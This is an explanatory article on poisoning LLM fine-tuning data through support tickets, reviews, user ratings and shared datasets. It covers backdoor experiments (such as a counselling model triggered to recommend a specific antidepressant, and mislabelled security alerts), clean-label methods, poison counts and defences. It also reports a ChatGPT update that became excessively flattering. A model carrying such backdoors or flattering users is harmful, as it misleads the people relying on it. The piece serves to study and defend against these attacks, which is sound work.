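# Data poisoning of fine-tuning data: how outsiders reach it, how much it takes, and why ordinary tests miss it

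## What fine-tuning data poisoning is and where the data comes from

Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can try this at several stages in the development of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. One stage is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task or style. This stage concerns ordinary organisations most, because many of them adapt existing models and few build their own from scratch. A retailer, for example, might want a model that handles questions about returns the way its best staff do. The training text often comes from people outside the organisation, such as customers, reviewers, users who click a thumbs-up, and strangers who publish web pages or share datasets. Any of them could, in principle,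 write something that the model learns from.

### How fine-tuning works

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast quantity of text. This training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a method as fine-tuning if it updates weights, whether it adjusts all of them or, like LoRA, saves computation by training only a small set of added ones.

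Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs, each made up of a prompt and the response the model should give. A harmless pair might have the prompt "Where can I find my invoice?" and the response "Open Account, then Billing, and choose the month you need." For each token of the response, the model computes a probability, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. After training on many such pairs, the model tends to answer new questions in the same way.

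Preference tuning uses judgements of which responses are better. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response gives only the time, while another gives the same time after three paragraphs of background. A rater who marks the short response as better has made a preference judgement, and so has a user who clicks thumbs down on the long one.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses two common methods for learning from such judgements. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses, each with a thumbs up or down. Both use the quantity log(p_new / p_old), where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a response and p_old is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to it. If the frozen copy gives the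 short egg answer a probability of 2% and the new model gives it 4%, the quantity is log 2, about 0.69. DPO widens the gap in this quantity between the preferred and the rejected response. KTO raises it for liked responses and lowers it for disliked ones, relative to how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy.

A few thousand examples can be enough for fine-tuning because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. For example, it can already write a curt answer or a rambling one, and training only has to make one more likely. Training also often goes through a small dataset several times, so each example affects the model more than once. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on about 1,000 examples each, for up to six passes. Ten poisoned examples in that set changed how the models handled one kind of writing task.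 Hillel and colleagues needed 2,000 preference examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to make a model favour invented facts.

### Poisoned weights and poisoned inputs

Data poisoning and prompt injection both involve planting text that makes a chatbot misbehave, but they differ in when the model processes that text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. The attacker needs control of some of the training data. Prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker puts instructions into the text that a finished model reads while it answers, and can do so by typing into the chat box or altering a document or web page that the system will fetch.

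Planting false pages for a chatbot to retrieve when it answers is different from poisoning its training data, though both are loosely called poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely announce the death of the US president. Retrieval is the likelier explanation, because a search summary normally draws on pages fetched for the query. Removing a bad page from the index can correct the next answer, but if a model has trained on that page, the learned behaviour remains until someone retrains or repairs the model. The same planted page can also turn up in search results now and be used as training text later.

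In marketing, "training" an AI agent on company data may not mean fine-tuning. According to Robylon (2026), a vendor of AI support agents, most teams that "train" an email agent on past tickets never change the model's weights; the agent looks up old answers and imitates their tone. This is a vendor's account of its own market, not a survey, but it is a reason not to assume that every support archive feeds a training run. One archive that does is that of Fin, a customer-service agent. Its makers train its models on de-identified data from past Fin interactions, excluding certain customers, such as those on European or Australian hosting and those who had already opted out. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, one such in-house model handles nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations.

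Definitions of data poisoning vary. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, also covers the manipulation of embeddings, which are numerical vectors that represent text. If those vectors are used only to look up documents, tampering with them doesn't change the language model's weights, so it is an attack on retrieval rather than fine-tuning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on bad data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself and hands over a finished, compromised model. The same organisation can be exposed to both, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints together as ways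 a coding agent may come to run malicious code.

### What poison can do to a model

The crudest aim is general degradation, or making the model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to early attacks on spam filters, in which researchers filled spam messages with words typical of legitimate mail so that the retrained filter began to block good messages. Such broad damage is usually easy to notice because ordinary performance figures fall. The recent Poison Fountain campaign attempts this kind of damage by asking website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that collect training text. When Landymore (2026) described its launch in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it was not yet clear how many sites would join or whether AI companies would filter the material out.

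A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if the trigger is present. The model behaves normally under almost all other conditions. Li and colleagues list themes, long passages of text and even a change of language among the triggers in published work, so a trigger need not be a strange string of characters.

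Trigger-free poisoning needs no special cue and affects a model's behaviour across a whole topic or task. Sun and colleagues poisoned models so that they worked an entity of the attacker's choosing, such as a country, into a certain type of creative writing. Any user who asked for that type of text could get the result. The line between this and a backdoor is not sharp, since one author may call a theme a trigger and another may call it a "targeted task". Unlike a backdoor with a secret cue, which usually has to be set off by someone who knows the cue, trigger-free poisoning affects people who have never heard of the attacker.

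Fine-tuning can make a model worse without any attacker being involved. Li and colleagues found that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety behaviour of a model that already had safety training. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after an update, that is a problem, but it is not by itself evidence of poisoning.

### How researchers measure it

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If 500 targeted prompts produce it 350 times, the ASR is 70%. The ASR depends on the setting in which it is measured. In the main comparison by Sun and colleagues, 11 of 12 models passed 70% in their most vulnerable configuration, but an attacker may not happen on that configuration, and the average over all models and configurations was 38.8%.

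Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves properly on inputs the attacker did not target. A careful attacker wants to leave it unchanged. Sun and colleagues measured an average difference of one percentage point between the poisoned models and the originals on three standard benchmarks. This small difference is a large part of why held-out evaluation (testing a model on examples set aside from training) often misses the poison.

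The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the contamination rate is their share of all training examples. Ten poisoned examples make a contamination rate of 1% in a set of 1,000, but only 0.01% in a set of 100,000. A large dataset gives more protection if the poison's effect depends on the rate than if it depends on the count.

A small poisoning rate can also mean a large number of poisoned examples. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, cites a finding by Carlini and others that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains. That is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million items. The rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. Sun and colleagues' ten poisoned examples made up about 1% of the examples but, in a typical run, 1.8% of the tokens, because they were longer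 than the rest.

### Who writes which part of an example

Outsiders rarely control a whole training set, and some of the channels through which their text enters it let them control only part of an example. The table shows who usually supplies each part.

| Channel | Input | Response | Label or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support conversations | Yes, the customer's messages | Usually no; staff or the company's own bot write it | Sometimes, as a satisfaction score |
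| Product and film reviews | Yes, the review text | Only if the model is learning to write reviews | Yes if the reviewer's stars serve as the label; no if the organisation assigns labels |
| User ratings | Yes, the prompt | No, the model writes it | Yes, thumbs up or down |
| Scraped pages | Yes | Yes, though the organisation decides how to cut pages into examples | Yes, where the page carries one |
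| Shared datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shared datasets give outsiders the most opportunity to poison fine-tuning data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that developers build instruction datasets partly by pooling existing ones, so a poisoned dataset can end up in others under a new name. Fendley and colleagues counted more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data.

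Outsiders can influence what a model learns most through the response column, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the responses. Developers often compute the training error on the response alone. Sun and colleagues did this, and the attack success rate fell substantially when they also counted the prompt's tokens. Someone who writes the responses can therefore directly train the model to produce false facts, slanted opinions or insecure code.

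Someone who writes only the input has less control over what the model learns. A customer can decide which situations appear in a support log, and how often, but the model learns to say a false claim from a complaint only if the reply repeats it or acts on it. The defence therefore depends partly on how the people or bots who answer usually respond.

A rating raises or lowers the odds of responses that the model has already produced, but it cannot insert text. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who picks the prompt and the rating while the model writes every word of the response, and still got false claims and insecure code into the trained model. Developers have taken comfort from the limits of ratings and from the idea that one user's ratings have little effect among millions.

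Poisoning attacks on classifiers, models that sort text into categories, depend on whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who does can attach wrong ones, which is called label flipping. An attacker who controls only the text must leave every label correct and rely on the wording, which is called a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as the standard case, because outsiders submit the files and antivirus tools assign the labels. In a review dataset labelled by the organisation's own staff, outsiders likewise control only the text. Vassilev and colleagues say that clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples, but *SAGE* points out that they survive the inspection that would expose a flipped label at once.

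### How much of this has happened outside the laboratory

Few real-world cases of data poisoning have been confirmed. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and list three documented cases. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. All three systems kept updating on incoming data, and none was a modern language model that an organisation had fine-tuned on a collected dataset.

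The list of known attacks may be short because attackers find other methods easier, especially prompt injection, or because victims do not notice, which is plausible for a backdoor that stays silent in normal use. With so few known attacks to study, nearly everything known about how well poisoning works on language models comes from experiments in which researchers act as both attacker and victim, and the set-up tends to favour the attacker. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Sun and colleagues trained for six passes over the data so that the full effect of 1% poisoned data could show, and they did not filter the poisoned examples before training. Such results show that poisoning can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a company that cleans its data.

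However, these channels are in use. OpenAI disclosed that its 25 April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model excessively flattering. The clicks came from ordinary users using the buttons as intended, not from an attacker.

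## Support tickets and other service conversations

Suppose a customer writes to a shoe shop: "My order came in a size 9 and I asked for an 8. Can I swap it?" An employee or chatbot explains how to return the pair, and the customer replies, "Great, thanks." Months later, that exchange may be one of several thousand examples in a fine-tuning dataset. How much the customer can influence the model depends on what the company does with the exchange before training on it.

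### From ticket to training pair

Helpdesk software stores messages together with facts about the conversation. At Intercom, which makes the support agent Fin, a training record typically holds the conversation between Fin and the customer, attributes such as the date and the length of the answer, and any help articles Fin retrieved, according to *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025). Intercom leaves out conversations between its clients' human staff and their customers, so the replies in these records are Fin's own.

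The company then has to choose which conversations to train on. Intercom, which makes Fin, announced that its in-house models would learn from "every successful resolution", at first to get better at choosing help articles. For billing, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. It may use a stricter definition to select training data. A company could also select conversations by satisfaction score, the rating customers give afterward.

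Smaller organisations can buy the whole process ready-made. In *AI Use Cases*, the automation vendor Tray.ai describes a pipeline that collects resolved tickets from programs such as Zendesk, Jira or ServiceNow and uses an OpenAI model to turn them into formatted training data. Tray.ai asks for at least 50 to 100 resolved tickets with clear questions and answers. In a set that small, one bad ticket is 1% to 2% of the data. This route is closing because new users can no longer access OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, according to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

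Before training, Fin's makers remove personal data with Microsoft Presidio, a tool that finds and strips identifying details. Doyle says Intercom also removes references to the client, such as its company name and address. This protects privacy, but a false statement about how long a warranty lasts contains no personal data and would normally pass through unchanged.

Formatting turns what is left into pairs. The prompt is the conversation up to a certain point and the response is the next reply, so a conversation with three replies can yield three pairs. Developers usually mask the customer's words so that the model trains on the reply alone. The quantity that training reduces is

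L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token belongs to the reply and 0 if the customer wrote it. The customer's sentences still matter, because they stand among the earlier tokens on which each prediction depends, and so the model learns which replies go with which kinds of message.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes this masking as standard practice for conversational fine-tuning, but it also includes a case where masking doesn't have its usual effect. The paper's models learn to play either side of a service conversation so that developers can generate test dialogues. When a model learns to play the customer, the customer's words are the response it is trained to produce, so anyone who has written to the helpdesk has supplied some of that training text.

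### Who writes the reply

In ordinary support models, the customer's words stay in the prompt, and over the past few years companies have also relied less on copying what their staff wrote. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2022) describes a system that first learned from a large volume of anonymised conversations between customers and staff. The system then showed staff a list of possible replies, and the one they accepted became the correct answer for further fine-tuning. For *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had 40 Airbnb support agents choose between two model-written replies while handling more than 5,000 real cases. An automated filter discarded 34.5% of the examples before the reply model was trained on the rest. The filter looked for poor adherence to the prompt and for inconsistencies between what agents marked and what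 they sent.

Staff replies can cause problems as training data even when they are correct. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a referral programme at T-Tech, using 4,270 historical conversations. They broke 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the company's documents and customer records. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support, often because the operator had access to records that the model did not. A model that copied those replies would learn to make claims without the information needed to support them.

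Stoianov and colleagues tried rewriting the replies to contain only supported claims. A model trained on the rewritten replies met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, against 80.4% for one trained on answers written by GPT-5.5, so they used the GPT-5.5 answers for supervised fine-tuning. The agent they deployed was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those with higher scores. The core of the score was p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and c measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer covers, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. If c is 1 but the evidence supports only half of the answer's claims, the formula gives 0.5.

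Stoianov and colleagues built this design for accuracy, but it also helps security. If a customer insists that a bonus is paid within a day and a hurried operator repeats it, the model is not rewarded for repeating the claim unless the documents and records support it. Companies that train directly on staff replies have no such check unless they add one.

Customers can also affect which replies are kept for training. For example, a support bot might wrongly promise free returns in 20 of 1,000 conversations. A filter for resolved conversations drops those 20 if the customers object, but keeps them if the customers say thank you, and the model is then trained further to make the promise. Customers have good reason to accept a mistake in their favour, so this can happen without an attacker. An attacker could cause the same problem with false praise, much as with the thumbs-up ratings that Hilel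 and colleagues studied.

A customer's influence is narrower still when the company trains the system's search model. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes a search model trained on data from about 2 million real customer queries, each paired with 40 candidate help articles. Articles that Fin had used in its answer and that a language model had scored highly became good examples, while unused articles with low scores became bad ones. The search model learned to place a query closer to one good article than to four bad ones, and its precision on Intercom's own test rose from 45.6% to 72.3%. Customers supplied the questions but not the articles or the labels, so the worst a planted query could do directly is push the search model towards the wrong help article.

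The share of the data that an attacker can plant also depends on the size of the archive. Intercom reports that Fin resolves almost 2 million issues a week, so 500 planted conversations would be about 0.025% of one week's total. If a shop fine-tunes on 2,000 tickets, the same 500 would be a quarter of its data.

### What the experiments tested

Searches of the research literature found no experiment that poisoned a model through real support tickets, and no confirmed attack through them is known. The closest experiments differ mainly in how much of the training example the attacker controls, and in most of them the attacker controls far more than a customer does.

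Of the published attacks, the one closest to what a customer could do is in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023). Software agents posing as users injected high levels of toxic language into general-conversation chatbots that developers keep retraining on recent chats. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on defending such chatbots, cites earlier work in which toxic samples making up 1% of the training set were enough to inject toxicity. Support desks are a harder target because a rude customer rarely gets a rude reply, and if the developer masks the customer's side of the conversation in training, the model does not learn to write the insults.

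#### Counselling conversations

The most detailed results on service-style dialogue come from Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on two Chinese collections of psychological counselling conversations, PsyDT (4,759 dialogues) and PsyDial (2,382 much longer dialogues). They added between 100 and 500 poisoned dialogues to each collection. In the simplest version of the attack, a particular emotional expression from the user was meant to trigger an immediate recommendation of a specific antidepressant.

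They tested each model on 134 separate conversations that contained the trigger. Two other language models judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both agreed. The table gives the results. The false-trigger rate is how often the planted behaviour appeared in clean test conversations.

| Model and dataset | ASR, 100 poisoned dialogues | ASR, 500 poisoned dialogues | Highest false-trigger rate |
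|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PsyDT | 16.4% | 84.3% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2-7B, PsyDT | 15.7% | 91.8% | 0.04% |
| Llama3-8B, PsyDial | 19.4% | 85.1% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2-7B, PsyDial | 8.2% | 82.1% | 0.48% |

Models trained only on the clean data never recommended the drug in these tests. On other measures, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones. For Llama3 on PsyDT, ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, was 28.30 without poison and 28.43 with 500 poisoned dialogues. BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences, went from 9.42 to 9.65. Language models also rated the counselling for empathy, strategy and attitude. The clean models averaged between 1.23 and 1.98, and the average did not fall by more than 0.05 points in any setting of this attack.

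The contamination rate in these experiments was below 0.6%, but Xia and colleagues measured it by conversational turns, and each poisoned dialogue contains only one bad reply among many good ones. Counted by dialogue, 500 poisoned examples make up about 9.5% of the PsyDT mixture and 17% of the PsyDial mixture. These larger figures are more relevant to a support manager who counts data by ticket. Even 100 poisoned dialogues, which gave an ASR below 20%, were 2% to 4% of the conversations.

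Xia and colleagues also tried to make the steering last. When the model had to follow a planned route over three replies, 500 poisoned dialogues gave an ASR of 57% to 66%. In open-ended conversations of 15 further replies, the poisoned models pushed the user towards professional help or treatment in 75% to 93% of replies. Clean models given the same conversation history did so in 43% to 67% of replies, since this is often reasonable advice in counselling. The poison added between 8 and 50 percentage points, and in most settings the difference shrank as the conversation went on.

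The direct attack also worked outside Chinese counselling. On an English emotional-support dataset, 137 poisoned dialogues produced an attack success rate of 95.5%. In a maths-tutoring dataset, 60 poisoned dialogues among 2,262 clean ones were enough to make the tutor endorse a student's wrong solution in 98.7% of triggered tests. The attack is therefore unlikely to depend on anything specific to therapy, and a product-support model could probably learn a bad reply the same way. The content filters that Xia and colleagues tried caught at most 0.6% of the poisoned dialogues.

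To get the bad reply into the data, the attack relies on two people working together, one as the person seeking help and the other as the counsellor. Both contribute to the same collection, so they can write both sides of a dialogue. This could fit a platform that recruits both tutors and students, or an outsourced helpdesk where a dishonest worker has an accomplice posing as a customer. A lone customer of a shop has no accomplice to write the reply. The experiment tested what a model would learn from 500 corrupted replies, but not how an outsider could get any into the data.

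#### Ticket routing and security alerts

Some companies use models to sort tickets and alerts, and the response in each training example is then just a label. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a small local version of Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,000 training samples for three tasks, including routing tickets to billing, technical support or delivery. They then planted a trigger in some tickets and relabelled them as billing. Before fine-tuning, 2% of triggered test tickets went to billing. This rose to between 76% and 98% at a poison rate of 5%, and to between 93% and 100% at a rate of 10%. Accuracy on clean inputs also rose, from 84% to at least 90%, mainly because the model had been trained on the tasks, so a buyer would have seen an improvement.

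These attackers changed the labels and ran the training themselves. On a real helpdesk, a customer may describe a delivery problem as a billing one, but staff usually move the ticket to the right team. If the company uses the team that ended up with the ticket as the training label, the label is then correct.

Sorting security alerts is a similar task with more at stake. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to classify alerts about suspicious programs as malicious or benign. They created 1,000 simple alerts, 850 of them benign, and added about 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign. Both poisoned models classified all of that user's malicious test alerts as benign.

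This result is less striking when compared with clean fine-tuning, because even without poison the Llama model passed 20% of the same alerts and the Qwen model passed 71%. The poison also lowered accuracy on the validation set, from 96% to 82.7% for Llama and from 86% to 82.7% for Qwen. Karlsen and Eilertsen stress that the poisoned models still did far better than the untuned ones, which scored about 18%.

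These figures could also come from a model that called every alert benign. Most of the alerts were benign, so such a model would score near 85% and would also pass all of the target user's alerts. The untuned Qwen model never called the target's alerts benign and scored 17.3%. That figure and 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model called every alert malicious and the other called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report a separate result for malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question. Without that result, the study is good evidence that bad labels can ruin an alert classifier, but weaker evidence that they can make it miss malicious alerts from one chosen user.

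The attacker in Karlsen and Eilertsen's study also publishes a finished model and advertises its benchmark score, which Fendley and colleagues would call model poisoning. An intruder on a company's network is in a position more like a customer's. The intruder's activity sets off the alerts, but an analyst decides how to classify them. The analyst would have to wrongly dismiss about a hundred alerts to produce the training data that Karlsen and Eilertsen used.

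## Product and film reviews

A reviewer supplies both a text and a rating, while a customer who writes to a helpdesk usually supplies only a question. If someone writes "The kettle boils quickly and the handle stays cool" and gives the kettle five stars, a developer can store the sentence as the input and "positive" as the label without paying anyone to read it. Developers commonly count four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative, and leave out three-star reviews.

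Reviews are also public and plentiful. Google Maps alone published more than 1 billion in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). Reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon are standard material for sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative. They also appear in collections for instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each with a written instruction. Companies use sentiment models to follow what people say about their products, so a model that counted complaints about one brand as praise would mislead them about that brand.

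### Poisoning a film-review classifier

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 67,439 sentences and phrases from film reviews. They wanted the classifier to label a text positive whenever it contained a phrase chosen by the attacker, such as the title of a film. This is a backdoor with an ordinary name as its trigger, so anyone who writes about the film sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

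Wallace and colleagues tested each of three phrases on 100 negative sentences. Fifty poisoned examples containing the phrase, less than 0.1% of the training set, were enough to make the classifier call all 100 sentences positive. A developer who noticed that the classifier was wrong about one film could fairly easily find and remove these examples by searching the training data for the film's title. That search would miss poisoned examples that share no words with the title, and fifty of those still produced an attack success rate of 49%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

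These concealed examples were often not fluent English, so Wallace and colleagues tried to find them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They ranked 6,970 training examples, leaving out sentence fragments. The most improbable 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, partly because genuine reviewers also write strange sentences. They also searched for training examples whose internal representations in the classifier were similar to those of the misclassified test sentences. Finding 42 of the 50 this way required inspecting 1,555 examples, and the defender must already know which phrase is affected.

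Making a model write negative text was harder than flipping a label. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and had to add at least 50 examples naming a chosen product before the model began to write negatively about it. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its outputs about the product were negative. They note that a real attacker would need some knowledge of the victim's dataset and type of model.

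### From one classifier to many tasks

A classifier like this one does only one task, so poisoning it affects only that task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poison in a few tasks would affect others. They used Tk-Instruct, a family of openly available instruction-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five for sentiment analysis and five for detecting toxic comments. They poisoned five of the ten: two sets of film reviews, one of Yelp reviews and two of online comments.

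Wan and colleagues then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training. Four were sentiment tasks, mostly on product reviews, and nine covered hate speech, threats and similar material. Every test text was negative and contained the chosen phrase. With 100 mislabelled examples in training, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive or harmless. Mislabelled examples drawn partly from film reviews had therefore caused errors in threat detection, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

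The hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of a training set of about 5,000. That rate was far higher than in the film-review experiment, and training went through the data ten times. A hundred bad reviews mixed into a much larger set may not have the same effect. Later experiments test to what extent the count matters more than the rate.

In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task if the text contained the phrase. They poisoned a small share of the 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 held-out tasks. Five poisoned examples in each affected task lowered scores on the held-out tasks by an average of 38.8 points. An unpoisoned model also lost about 8 points when they added the phrase to the test texts, because some of the unchanged reference answers no longer fitted, but most of the drop came from the poison. The poisoned models'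 answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model.

#### Does a larger model help?

Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the classification experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the 770-million one. The 11-billion model made about as many as the 3-billion one, which was already close to the maximum. In the experiment on all kinds of tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0.

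Later work has not produced a simple rule about model size either. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a study in which larger models could become highly susceptible to small shares of poison in some settings. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison planted in pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the poison entered at a different stage, so the result does not refute Wan and colleagues. Given this mixed evidence, an organisation has no good reason to choose a model by size as protection against poisoning.

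Experiments on newer models have confirmed that a few examples can be enough, though the effect does not always spread to other tasks. Sun and colleagues poisoned 12 recent models to produce a behaviour on one kind of writing task, and on other tasks it appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on average. Wan and colleagues instead tied the behaviour to a phrase, which triggered it across different tasks. A developer who checks only the task that a dataset was collected for could miss behaviour that spreads in this way.

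#### What the defences cost

Wan and colleagues tried three defences on the 3-billion-parameter model with 100 mislabelled examples: stopping training early, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and removing the examples with the highest loss (the model's error in training).

| Defence | Targeted texts misclassified | Reduction in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
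| None | 92.8% | None |
| Two passes over the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| One tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |

All three work because the poison conflicts with the rest of the data and the model takes longer to learn it. Ordinary accuracy rises quickly in the first passes through the data, while most of the poison's effect comes between the third and sixth. Wallace and colleagues saw the same delay in their film-review classifier.

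The filter depends heavily on timing. After two passes, the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss included half of the poisoned ones. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, so their loss was no longer unusual. A developer would then have had to discard 53.2% of the training set to remove half of them. For every row of the table, a developer who doesn't know about the attack would see the loss of accuracy at once but couldn't measure the benefit, shown in the middle column.

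### Why correct labels are no guarantee

A mislabelled example might pair the label "positive" with a complaint about a kettle. A clean-label attack needs correctly labelled examples, such as one that pairs the same label with a favourable review of the kettle.

It can still do harm because a model learns from patterns across examples. Wan and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each word:

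p(positive) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where xᵢ is the number of times word i appears, wᵢ is its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. Suppose "broke" has a weight of −2 and a brand name has a weight of 0. A review that says the brand's kettle broke then has a 12% probability of being positive, if the other words count for nothing. If training raises the weight of the brand name to 3, the sum becomes 1 and the probability rises to 73%. The customer is still complaining, but the classifier now files the complaint as praise.

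Both kinds of poison can raise the weight of the name. Mislabelled examples do it faster because the other words in a complaint point towards "negative" and the name has to outweigh them. In a favourable review, words such as "excellent" account for the label, so training raises the name's weight less. A large language model is more complicated than a list of word weights, but the measured results fit this account. Wan and colleagues got a misclassification rate of 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples, compared with 92.8% with mislabelled ones. With more correctly labelled examples, the rate rose to 71.6% at 200 and 77.6% at 400. The smallest model reached 24.8%.

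A person checking the labels would catch a complaint marked "positive", which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as obviously wrong on close inspection. A poisoned review that is favourable would pass, because its label is correct. Replacing the reviewers' stars with labels from the company's own staff would not help, because the staff would choose the same label. Any sign of poisoning would be in the dataset as a whole. For example, a brand might almost never appear in a negative review, though a very good product could produce the same pattern.

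Attacks are harder when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, but that added difficulty may shrink. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) reports stronger attacks using correctly labelled examples on two film-review datasets and one hate-speech dataset. Kirci and Gursoy attacked small, older classifiers, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to current models.

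### Fake reviews on real platforms

People post huge numbers of fake reviews to influence shoppers and search rankings. The cases below show how much dishonest text enters this channel and how much of it the platforms catch before a developer could collect it, but none is evidence that anyone tried to poison a model.

Samantaray reports that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025. This figure covers every breach of Google's rules, so the number of fake reviews must be lower. Tripadvisor (2025) reports 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, about 9% of the 31.1 million that users submitted. In 54% of the fraudulent reviews, a business or someone connected with it praised that business. Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews that it judged to be AI-generated.

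Yelp reports that in 2025 it did not recommend 17% of reviews and its staff removed another 11%. G2 (2026), a review site for business software, removed 31,014 fake reviews, according to its summer report, and published only 63.3% of the reviews it received. The platforms use different categories, so their percentages can't be used to rank them by honesty. The figures also leave out fakes the platforms missed, and nobody knows how many there are.

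Some fake reviews come from organised sellers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes markets, often on Facebook, where businesses offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's consumer commission alleges one provider sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, using AI-written text and reviewers recruited on Telegram.

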